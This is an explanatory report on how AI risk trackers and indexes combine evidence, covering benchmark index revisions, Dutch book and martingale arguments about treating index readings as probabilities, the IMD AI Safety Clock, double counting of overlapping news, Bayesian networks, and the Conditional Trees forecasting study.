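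They stopped there and didn't calculate a total for each scenario. The next table does it for them, by averaging each scenario's predictors after changing the sign of those that the scenario expects to fall:

| Predictor | Metrics | Departure | Domestic & Securitized expects | Virtually Integrated expects | Tense Balance expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 4 | 0.6 | Rise | Fall | Rise |
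| Defense Department spending on AI research | 2 | 0.2 | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Commercial spending on AI research | 3 | 0.2 | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Migration of skilled workers | 1 | −0.3 | Fall | Rise | Not used |
| Remote tech economy | 1 | 5.2 | No rise | Rise | Not used |
| **Signed average** | | | **−0.86** | **+0.86** | **+0.33** |
| **Without the remote tech economy** | | | **+0.23** | **−0.23** | **+0.33** |

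Virtually Integrated has the highest score by a wide margin. Yet Page and colleagues, who used tick marks to show which predictors fitted which scenario, concluded that the other two scenarios were the most likely. The difference comes from one metric, the share of software engineering jobs that allow remote work. Without it, Virtually Integrated falls from first to last. The metric's departure of 5.2 is almost five times as large as any other, presumably because few such jobs were remote before the pandemic and the share had been steady.

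A milder change has nearly the same effect. If the builder capped departures at 2, so that no single metric could dominate, Virtually Integrated would score 0.22 and Tense Balance would lead with 0.33. Virtually Integrated leads only if the cap is above about 2.6, and any good argument for a cap of 2 would probably support a cap of 3 nearly as well.

Page and colleagues wrote that they did not calculate totals because, with so few metrics and predictors, a second round of averaging would magnify errors from the choice and weighting of the metrics without adding insight to make up for it. The table suggests they were right. They were also right that the method could warn policymakers about changes they might otherwise miss, since a departure of 5.2 is a big change on any scale.

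Their claim that technical choices matter little is harder to accept in general. They argue that they are looking only for big changes, which shouldn't depend on debatable details such as the projection algorithm. This works for detecting a jump in remote work, but judging which scenario is coming depends on how much that jump counts compared with a drop in trade.

With Bayes' theorem, the effect of the jump depends on how likely it was under each scenario. The pandemic was going to make remote work jump in 2020 whatever happened between the US and China. If the chance of such a jump was 90% under Virtually Integrated and 75% under each of the other two scenarios, and all three started out equally likely, the jump would move Virtually Integrated from 33% to 37.5%. The jump was a huge surprise compared with the past trend, which is what trend departure measures, but it was only weak evidence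 about the scenarios.

In 2025, tensions between the US and China were high and the AI industry was booming, which most closely matches the Tense Balance scenario. The tick marks had favoured that scenario and one other. This single case is weak evidence about which method is better.

### A capability index with moving tests

An index can also change because its builder adds an indicator. Suppose the invented index from the start of the report, which stood at 64 with three indicators, gains a fourth that stands at 30. The builder gives it a weight of 20% and scales the other weights down proportionally. The index falls to 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 30, or about 57, although nothing in the world has changed. In Bayesian updating, a new indicator has its own likelihood ratio. If a value of 30 is equally likely whether or not the outcome is coming, that ratio is 1 and the probability stays the same.

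A real example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index is a weighted average of results on about ten tests. It measures ability, not risk, but a risk tracker might use this kind of number as an indicator. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Three days later it released version 4.2 of the index, followed by version 4.3, in which the same model scored 53.

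The other leading models fell by similar amounts over the two revisions. Claude Opus 5 went from 63 to 51, Claude Fable 5 from 62 to 50, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 61 to 47. None of the models had become worse. Version 4.2 dropped a science test and added two harder tests of office work. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 scored 91% on the old test and 52% on the new one. The test counts for 10% of the index, so the replacement alone took about 4 points off Fable 5.1's score.

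The company had good reasons to do this. In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis explained that the science test was saturated, meaning that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. If every strong model scores about 90% on a test with a weight of 10%, the test adds about 9 points to each model's total and doesn't help rank them. The company also wanted more tests with private questions, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. Private tests rose from 20% to 40% of the weight in version 4.2, and to 45% in version 4.3. The company had delayed changes to keep the index stable during a run of major releases.

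If the revisions had lowered all scores by the same amount, a reader could simply add the points back. They also changed the order of the models, however. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (until 4 September) | 66 | Behind Fable 5.1 | About 0 |
| 4.2 (from 4 September) | First | Second | 4 points |
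| 4.3 (September) | 53 | 53 | 6 points |
| 5 (from October) | 49 | 57 | Not compared |

OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* summarized the first result as similar performance to GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher price. Less than a week later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with the leader. Under version 5, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra 57, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Anthropic's model 49 at its highest effort setting and 50 at the next one down. Someone who asked in early September which of the two models was better would have got the opposite answer from someone who asked in November.

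Neither answer is wrong, because no fact about the world determines how much each test should count. Astra does better on the terminal and document tests, and Fable 5.1 did better on some of the tests that version 5 removed. A user who mainly wants help at the command line should look at the terminal test and ignore the total.

Statisticians deal with similar changes in price indexes by *chain-linking*. When the basket of goods changes, they calculate the index with both baskets for one period and multiply the old series by the ratio between the two. That wouldn't work well here, because the linked series would depend heavily on the model chosen for the link. The ratio of the newer score to the version 4.3 score is 1.08 for Astra (57/53), 0.92 for Fable 5.1 (49/53) and 0.77 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (37/48, with the 37 taken from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*).

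An earlier revision, version 4.0 in January 2026, lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below to leave room for future models, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 64.9 for that model, and Artificial Analysis gave it 60 after the June revision. A chart of the highest published score over the year would therefore seem to show several sudden drops in ability, even though the models kept getting better.

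Artificial Analysis may also change the scale of one of the tests, AA-Briefcase, which has the largest weight among the office tests. The test compares models with each other and rates them by *Elo*, a system from chess in which the winner gains points. The company converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. A model with an Elo of 1,700 gets 0.6, which adds 9 points to its index at the test's weight of 15%. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so a later model can't change an earlier one's score in the way year C changed A and B. But it says it may update the 500 and the 2000 as models improve. If the 2000 became 3000, the same model would get 0.4 and lose 3 points, and a gap of 100 Elo points between two models would shrink from 0.75 points on the index to 0.5.

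A tracker can still use an index like this one if it records the version with every score. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields in an online gallery of model designs, because a difference between the scores may come from the tests as well as from the models. This leaves gaps in the data, and on 2 November only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a version 5.0 score.

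A tracker based on Bayes' theorem would also need to record the test version, since a top score of 60 is much stronger evidence of progress on the harder tests than on the easier ones. The change of version itself should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a testing company will replace worn-out tests whether or not a catastrophe is coming. However, the fact that the tests wore out so quickly is some evidence of fast progress.

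## Can an index reading be treated as a probability?

Readers may take a score of 64 out of 100 to mean a 64% chance of something bad, even when the index's builder didn't intend that. Whether this is harmless depends on whether the score follows the rules of probability.

### Four requirements

A probability needs a defined event and a date, and most indexes have neither. Midnight on IMD's AI Safety Clock is closer to a defined event, but nobody can check whether uncontrolled AGI "could" have become dangerous, and the clock has no date. IMD also hasn't published a way to turn minutes into a percentage, so 18 minutes to midnight could be read as 98.75% on a 24-hour dial or 70% on a dial that covers only the last hour.

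The probabilities of an event and of its absence must add up to 1. A simple weighted average can pass this test. The invented index of 64 combined indicators of 80, 60 and 30 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting each indicator from 100 gives a safety index of 10 + 12 + 14 = 36, and 64 + 36 = 100. A geometric mean fails, since the same indicators and weights give 60.3 for risk and 31.6 for safety, which add up to 91.9. Passing the test doesn't show that an index measures the chance of an event, because the full and empty percentages of a glass also add up to 100 and neither is a probability.

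The probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose one index tracks whether an American company will be the first to lose control of a powerful AI system and stands at 40, and another tracks whether a Chinese company will be the first and stands at 30. An overall index with equal weights would stand at 35, but if 40 and 30 were probabilities, the chance of either outcome would be 70%. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted average always lies between its parts. The chance that at least one of several things happens can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one.

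Finally, an event can't be more likely to happen by an earlier deadline than by a later one. Someone who reads an undated index value of 64 as a 64% probability has to use it for both 2030 and 2040, which would be right only if the event had no chance of first happening in the 2030s.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The best-known argument for the axioms of probability uses bets, and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It relies on the idea of a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. It assumes that someone who gives an event a 64% probability would pay $64 for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and would sell the bet at the same price.

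Suppose a tracker publishes a risk score of 64 and a safety score of 50, and a reader takes them as the percentage chances that a deadly accident will and won't happen before 2036. The reader would pay $64 for a bet that returns $100 if the accident happens, and $50 for a bet that returns $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the reader spends $114 to get $100 back and loses $14 either way. If the two scores added up to less than 100, a bookmaker could buy both bets from the reader instead, and the reader would again be sure to lose money.

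The other requirements work the same way. A reader who took the scores of 40, 30 and 35 as probabilities would buy a $100 bet on each company, for $40 and $30, and sell a $100 bet on "either company" for $35. If one of the outcomes happens, the reader wins $100 on one bet and pays $100 on another. If neither happens, no bet pays out. The reader loses $35 either way. Someone who gives an accident a 50% chance before 2030 and a 40% chance before 2040 would buy the first bet for $50 and sell the second for $40, losing $10, or $110 if the accident happens in the 2030s.

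The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* goes through the proof for each axiom. It also covers the converse, proved independently by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955, that someone whose prices obey the axioms can't face a guaranteed loss from a finite set of bets at those prices. The argument needs this result because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if everyone were open to sure losses anyway.

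The main objection is that nobody has to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that going to Venice exposes you to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is hardly a reason to stay away. Most people never meet a bookmaker who is out to ruin them, and they can turn one down if they do. The bets can also go the other way. The reader with scores of 64 and 50 would happily sell the pair for $114 and make a sure $14. (Hájek's answer to this last point is that a sensible person accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones, so someone who obeys the axioms would take the $114 too.)

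It seems better to treat the bets as a way to expose an inconsistency, which is how Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence. One of the two bets is certain to pay $100, so the pair is worth $100. The reader's scores imply a value of $114, which is a mistake even if no money changes hands.

### Lewis's argument for updating

The axioms apply to the probabilities someone holds at one time and don't settle how to revise them when news arrives. The philosopher David Lewis found a Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating as well, which Paul Teller published in 1973 with credit to Lewis. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Lewis proved that anyone who follows a different updating rule is open to a sure loss in certain natural situations.

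The rule of adding 15 points for a worrying audit makes a good example. Take a reader who starts at 50% and gives the audit a 40% chance of appearing. Bayes' theorem would move this reader to 75% if it does, but the reader plans to move to 65%. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer three bets:

1. Now, the reader pays $4 for a bet that pays $10 if the audit appears.
2. Also now, the reader pays $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the audit appears and the bad outcome then happens. If the audit doesn't appear, the bookmaker refunds the $75.
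3. If the audit appears, the reader, now at 65%, sells the bookmaker a $100 bet on the outcome for $65.

Each bet is fair by the reader's own probabilities at the time. This is how they turn out:

| Bet | No audit | Audit, outcome happens | Audit, outcome doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the audit | −$4 | +$6 | +$6 |
| On the outcome, if the audit appears | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| On the outcome, sold later | Not made | −$35 | +$65 |
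| **Total** | **−$4** | **−$4** | **−$4** |

The loss equals the chance of the audit times the size of the error, which here is 40% of $10, or $4. A reader who planned to move to 74% would lose only 40 cents. A similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that planning to move too far also leads to a sure loss, with the bets reversed.

The main objection is that a bookmaker can also exploit people who are being sensible. Suppose someone going to a party thinks there is a 40% chance that they'll be fit to drive home, but knows that by midnight they'll be drunk and 95% sure that they're fit to drive. A bookmaker could profit from the difference, but it would be foolish to adopt the drunken opinion in advance. These bets seem to support a principle called *Reflection*, which requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. *Diachronic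 Dutch book arguments* notes that the principle has many compelling counter-examples, and considers whether we should reject the whole family of arguments, including Lewis's. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the good arguments from the bad. The same paper argues that this test is wrong, so the question seems to be open.

Lewis's argument also applies only to someone with a settled rule for updating. A bookmaker can't plan a series of bets against a panel that judges every item afresh, although the panel might still update badly.

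### Why a probability shouldn't drift

Reflection holds for people who update by Bayes' theorem and expect to go on doing so. That is why, for the reader with a prior of 10%, the two possible results of waiting for the audit (25% if it appears, 5.3% if it doesn't) averaged out to 10% when weighted by their probabilities. Such a probability is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. So if you know that you'll be more worried next month, you already have a reason to be more worried today.

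A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. In this example, the probability has a 76% chance of falling by 4.7 points and a 24% chance of rising by 15 points if the audit appears. Weighted by their chances, the two changes are each about 3.6 points (0.76 × 4.7 and 0.24 × 15), so they cancel out.

The event also has to stay the same. The chance of a deadly accident "within the next ten years" can rise predictably from one year to the next because the ten-year period moves, whereas the chance of a deadly accident before 2036 can't. The rule against predictable drift also applies to a Metaculus index that consists of an expected value.

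### Measuring movement

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test that works without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They defined two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up more certain.

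The proof takes two lines. If p is today's probability and q is tomorrow's, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is already known today, and the expected value of p − q is zero because today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. So the right side averages zero, whether over one day or many. In the audit example, expected movement is 0.24 × 0.15² + 0.76 × 0.047² = 0.0071. Uncertainty starts at 0.09 and averages 0.0829 afterwards, so it also falls by 0.0071.

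A tracker that reads 20%, 40%, 20%, 40% and 20% in successive months has a movement, or sum of squared monthly changes, of 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. Its uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at both the start and the end. For a question that eventually gets an answer, expected movement over its whole life equals the uncertainty at the start. This tracker has therefore already moved as much as expected over the question's whole life, without any reduction in uncertainty.

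This series alone doesn't prove that the keeper is incoherent. A coherent forecaster at 20% can reach 40% at most half the time, since otherwise the average would be above 20%. From 40%, the forecaster can fall back to 20% at most three quarters of the time, with the remaining quarter going to 100%. The whole series therefore has a chance of at most 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 14%, which is unusual but not shocking. A formula in a working paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), gives a movement limit of about 2.18 for a question that starts at 20%, and a coherent forecaster exceeds that limit at most 5% of the time. Reaching it would take 55 swings of 20 points, though Augenblick and Rabin describe such limits as very conservative. Data from many questions provide a much stronger test.

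### What forecasters' movements look like

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large datasets. A ratio of 1 is what Bayes' theorem implies on average, and a higher ratio means too much movement:

| Whose probabilities | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website whose algorithm predicts baseball games | 11,753 | 0.93 |
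| Prices on Betfair, a betting market, during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Random error in how people report their beliefs could explain this only if the error were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 points for a belief of 50%. Excess movement also seems to be a personal habit. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. The betting market did better, and its ratio fell to 1.01 when the smallest trades were excluded.

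People who overreact to news, or forget what they knew before it, change their estimates too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most headlines are weak evidence, so anyone who updates an AI tracker after each one should worry about overreacting.

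In March 2023 a forum user applied the test to the community forecasts for 5,335 Metaculus questions, using the second half of each question's life. Average movement was 0.0238 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0191. For the 199 questions about AI, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144. The ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty was therefore about 1.25 overall and 1.5 for AI questions, which would mean even more excess movement than among the volunteers.

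The forum user reached a milder conclusion, that the data don't allow us to reject Bayesian updating, because the p-values for individual questions averaged about 0.4. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts were Bayesian.) But a single question rarely has enough movement to show anything, and averaging the p-values doesn't test all the questions together. The user also calculated a ratio for each question and averaged those, which gave a puzzling −43. Augenblick and Rabin warn against this average because its expected value varies among forecasters who follow Bayes' theorem. The ratios of 1.25 and 1.5 are rough too, since the data seem to include questions about quantities, for which p(1 − p) isn't the right measure of uncertainty.

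Forecasts were less accurate on questions where they moved more, with a correlation of 0.26. This needn't mean that updating makes forecasts worse, since surprising news both changes people's minds and makes a question hard to predict.

### The readings of the IMD clock

IMD (2025) lists the first four settings of its AI Safety Clock, and the IMD announcement of March 2026 adds a fifth:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Change | Some of IMD's reasons |
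|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | Rapid advances in language models |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 forward | First breakthroughs in AI agents |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 forward | Cheap, powerful open models and US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 forward | GPT-5, companies deploying agents, AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 forward | Agents in mainstream use, military AI |

All four moves have been forward. This alone doesn't prove anything, even if we treat the clock as a probability. If forward and backward moves were equally likely, four forward moves in a row would happen one time in 16. And they needn't be equally likely. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Suppose there are ten days left and a 6.7% chance of a gaffe each day, so he starts with a 50% chance of winning. Each day without a gaffe raises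 this, to 54%, 57%, 62% and so on up to 100%. Half the time there is no gaffe, and a forecaster who does everything right revises the probability upwards ten times in a row. The clock's four forward moves could similarly come from 18 months in which effective regulation might have arrived and didn't.

It's also possible that 29 minutes was too far from midnight. Someone who starts with a poor estimate and updates it correctly will tend to move towards a better one.

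The movement test can't settle whether the clock's readings are probabilities, because it needs a scale for converting minutes to percentages. On a one-hour dial, the readings run from 52% to 70%. Their movement is 0.009 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.040, so the clock has moved too little for how much more certain it has become, as if IMD were underreacting to news. On a 24-hour dial, both numbers change. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that a single series can't be rejected for moving too little, and that when nobody knows the range of possible values, any series could be nearly certain to occur for some coherent forecaster.

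IMD's expectations for the clock are more informative than the clock's movements so far. In September 2025, IMD wrote that the hands were likely to keep moving forward without stronger safeguards. In March 2026, it wrote that the clock might stabilize or move closer to midnight. It did not mention the clock moving back, although the clock's director has said elsewhere that good rules could turn it back.

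Suppose IMD thinks there's a 70% chance that the clock's next move is 2 minutes forward, a 20% chance of no move, and a 10% chance of a move back. If the clock followed the same rule as a probability, its expected change would be zero, so the possible move back would have to be 14 minutes (0.7 × 2 = 0.1 × 14). That would put the hands at 32 minutes to midnight, further away than they have ever been. If the possible move back is only 2 minutes, the expected change is 1.2 minutes forward, and under the same rule the clock should already be at 16.8 minutes to midnight.

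IMD's statement of September 2025 was conditional, so it is coherent in itself. A forecaster can expect a higher probability if safeguards don't improve, as long as the present number accounts for the chance that they will. But if IMD expects a forward move overall, the clock can't be the probability of a fixed event. It could still be a reasonable measure of present conditions, which can change predictably, like the water level in a filling bath.

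### The reply that a clock is only a symbol

IMD could fairly answer that none of this applies to its clock, because a symbol doesn't have to obey the probability axioms and nobody has offered bets based on the reading of 18 minutes to midnight. IMD (2024) called the first setting a "symbolic representation" when it launched the clock, and still describes the clock as a way to raise awareness, not alarm.

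That seems right about the number, but not about all the claims IMD makes with it. IMD states on its page that the risk gets higher as the clock gets closer to midnight, and at the launch the clock's director spoke of moving "from a time of medium risk to one of high risk". These are claims about how likely or how bad something is, and they can be wrong. A weaker version of the rule against drift also applies to them. If IMD were sure that it would call the risk higher in six months, it should call the risk higher now.

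Readers don't seem to take the clocks as symbols. The trade website Electronics Media ran the headline *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) covered the Doomsday Clock under the headline *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), which puts the world only 85 seconds from "extinction". According to the article, the scientists think the overall risk is now worse than at the tensest point of the Cold War.

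According to the same article, some researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10%. A reader who converted 85 seconds to midnight into a percentage on a one-hour dial would get 97.6%. The two numbers measure different things, since the Doomsday Clock covers much more than AI and its midnight needn't mean extinction. But the headline puts the clock's number next to the word "extinction", so a reader could easily conclude that extinction is almost certain.

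## What if several pieces of evidence overlap?

Most of the calculations so far have treated each piece of evidence as separate, but news about AI often overlaps. One audit can lead to a dozen articles, a hearing in parliament and a fall in the audited company's share price, and someone who scores all of them counts much of the same evidence several times.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a parliamentary hearing, like the worrying audit, has a 60% chance of happening if the bad outcome is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Each event then has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, and someone who starts at 10% and multiplies the odds by 3 for each event ends at 50%.

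But hearings tend to follow audits. Suppose that once the audit is out, there is a 90% chance of a hearing if the outcome is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. (This fits the overall figures if hearings without an audit have chances of 15% and 5%.) The hearing is then almost worthless as further evidence, with a ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the correct answer is 27%. The general rule is

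posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the audit × ratio for the hearing, given the audit

The last ratio is P(hearing | audit, outcome) divided by P(hearing | audit, no outcome). The *naive Bayes* shortcut uses the hearing's ordinary ratio of 3 instead, which is right only if the audit and the hearing are conditionally independent.

Adding points also counts the overlap twice. Adding 15 points for each event raises the score from 10 to 40. Using logarithms doesn't help, because adding about 4.8 decibans for each event gives 9.5, while the two events together justify only 5.3.

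When tests in a composite index overlap, what they both measure may get more weight than the builder intended. Two of the six tests in CAIS's Risk Index, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, measure how models behave in text-based scenarios and games. If they mostly measure the same tendency, it gets a third of the index's weight instead of a sixth. The builder may want that, but should choose it deliberately.

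Overlap also affected Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Naive Bayes did better than the other methods overall, but in 5 of 24 cases the expert preferred the answers of a method that usually did worse. Heckerman attributed this to the program's knowledge base leaving out subtle links between features. Naive Bayes counted the shared evidence more than once, so its answers were too confident.

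People also make this mistake without using a formula. *Correlation neglect* means treating agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several experimental studies of it. In the paper's model, a person has some information and asks an AI that has partly the same information. The overlap makes the AI's answer less informative, and the person also counts the shared information twice. A keeper who reads the news and then asks a language model that has read the same news is in much the same position.

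### How much is another report worth?

The usual advice to count each source once is correct for exact copies, but two journalists who interview the same whistleblower may each learn something the other missed.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for reports whose errors follow a bell curve. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then k reports are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

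They also worked out exact values for reports that simply say yes or no and are right 65% of the time. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. The last column of this table applies their values to a prior of 10%:

| Correlation between reports from one source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 reports | 42% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 24% |
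| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 20% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 report | 17% |

Counting only the earliest report from each source can be less accurate than counting them all. At a correlation of 0.3, its average squared error was 0.024, compared with 0.009 for counting every report. At a correlation of 0.6, it was more accurate, with an error of 0.012 compared with 0.021.

Shao and colleagues gave the same problems to language models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for the overlap almost perfectly, and telling them to count each source once made their answers worse when the reports were independent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of overlap, and treated three copies as 2.9 separate reports. But the prompts stated exactly how strongly the reports depended on each other. Someone tracking AI outcomes has to guess that, so the best models' near-perfect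 scores are probably weak evidence of how well they would handle a week of headlines.

An easier defence is to group the evidence. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, use 206 indicators to estimate how probable it is that an AI system or an animal is conscious. They assume that the indicators are conditionally independent and admit that this is unrealistic. They illustrate the problem with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on the same wire service would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker than two independent reports.

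Their model limits double counting because the indicators affect the result only through a smaller set of general features, such as attention or self-modelling. Suppose 60% of conscious systems have some feature and 20% of other systems do. Then the indicators of that feature can at most triple the odds that a system is conscious, however many there are, because even certainty that the feature is present would only triple them. A tracker can do the same by listing articles under the event they report. Once we are certain that the audit exists, another article saying so should add nothing.

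### Dangers that need several conditions at once

When pieces of evidence overlap, the later piece should get a smaller likelihood ratio than it would alone. If a danger requires two conditions at once, the later piece should get a larger ratio.

Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic requires both a model that can design a dangerous pathogen and weak safeguards in the industry. There's a 40% chance such a model will exist by some date. If it does, there's a 50% chance that safeguards will be weak, because the competition that produced the model also led companies to cut corners. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of weak safeguards is 26% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%).

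We can combine the two conditions by averaging their probabilities, by multiplying them, or with a *Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between variables that depend on each other and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The network here has one arrow, from the model to the safeguards.

| What we learn | Average | Product | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
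| Nothing yet | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| The model exists | 63% | 26% | 50% |
| The model doesn't exist | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Safeguards are weak | 70% | 40% | 77% |
| Safeguards are strong | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The network gives the probability that both conditions hold. The average stays above zero even when one condition is certainly absent, and this compensability is a mistake for a danger that needs both. The product correctly falls to zero in that case, but it ignores the link between the conditions. Learning that safeguards are weak raises the probability that the model exists from 40% to 77%, and only the network accounts for this.

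Naive Bayes also gets this case wrong. As evidence that both conditions hold, the model's existence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and weak safeguards have a likelihood ratio of 13.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by both ratios gives a probability of 93%, but someone who has confirmed both conditions should be at 100%. Shiller and colleagues point out a similar weakness in their own model, which lets two features contribute independently even when some theories of consciousness treat them as jointly necessary.

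Sometimes one piece of evidence makes another less worrying. Suppose a company suddenly withdraws a model, and the reason could be a dangerous discovery or a copyright lawsuit. News of the lawsuit should lower our probability of a dangerous discovery. Someone keeping a weighted score of safety news would probably give the lawsuit no points, because it has nothing to do with safety. *BARD* (2020), which describes a way for groups to build Bayesian networks together, calls this kind of inference *explaining away* and notes that people find it difficult but the networks handle it correctly.

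The main drawback of a network is the number of probabilities somebody has to estimate. If every condition can depend on every other, two yes-or-no conditions need 3 numbers, four need 15 and ten need 1,023. Modellers reduce the number by leaving out arrows they think are unimportant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists computation and the choice of numbers as limits on how far networks can scale. It recommends networks for cases such as cyberattacks with several stages, in which later stages can succeed only if earlier ones did. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each of its risk scenarios as a network. But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls the method underexplored in managing AI risk.

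### The Conditional Trees study

The best evidence on how people combine warning signs about AI comes from McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or on risks to humanity's survival, and three *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

The researchers asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. The events had to be at least 10% likely. The team turned the responses into 75 questions that could be answered definitively later, and used one-minute forecasts to choose a shorter list.

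Eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the shorter list. They estimated P(c), the probability that the warning sign appears, and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if it does. Eleven experts did the same for random subsets of the questions, so four to six experts answered each one. Before considering any signs, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction, P(U), at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%. The study partly inspired Metaculus's indexes, which leave out the conditional forecasts.

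### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find the questions most worth asking, so they ranked them by *value of information*:

value = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the answer wouldn't change the forecast. The formula weights the size of each possible update by its probability. The researchers then divide the result by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. This gives the percentage of the uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

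Value of information differs from the strength of evidence. Suppose the prior is 10% and two signs each have a likelihood ratio of 3 when they appear. The worrying audit, with chances of 60% and 20%, has a value of information of about 10% of the maximum. A rarer sign, with chances of 3% and 1%, has only about 0.35%, because it will probably never appear. If it does appear, it should change our estimate exactly as much as the audit would. Value of information is useful for deciding what to watch, but anyone who used it to set the points for evidence that has already arrived would undercount the rare signs.

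The experts measured a sign's strength by its *relative risk*, which is P(U|c)/P(U), or how many times more likely extinction becomes if the sign appears. A combination of heavy AI spending, expert agreement that controlling AI is very hard, and too little political attention had an average relative risk of 4.2. A lack by 2070 of any very capable AI that does well on safety tests had a relative risk of only 1.5. Yet the second sign scored higher (14.7% of the maximum, compared with 10.2%), partly because the experts thought it much more likely to appear (46%, compared with 19%).

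The same sign can also count in opposite directions for different people. The superforecasters' relative risk for that 2070 question was 0.8, so the sign reassured them slightly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have expected a world without safe advanced AI to have no advanced AI at all. Anyone keeping a running tally has to choose whether the sign adds or subtracts points.

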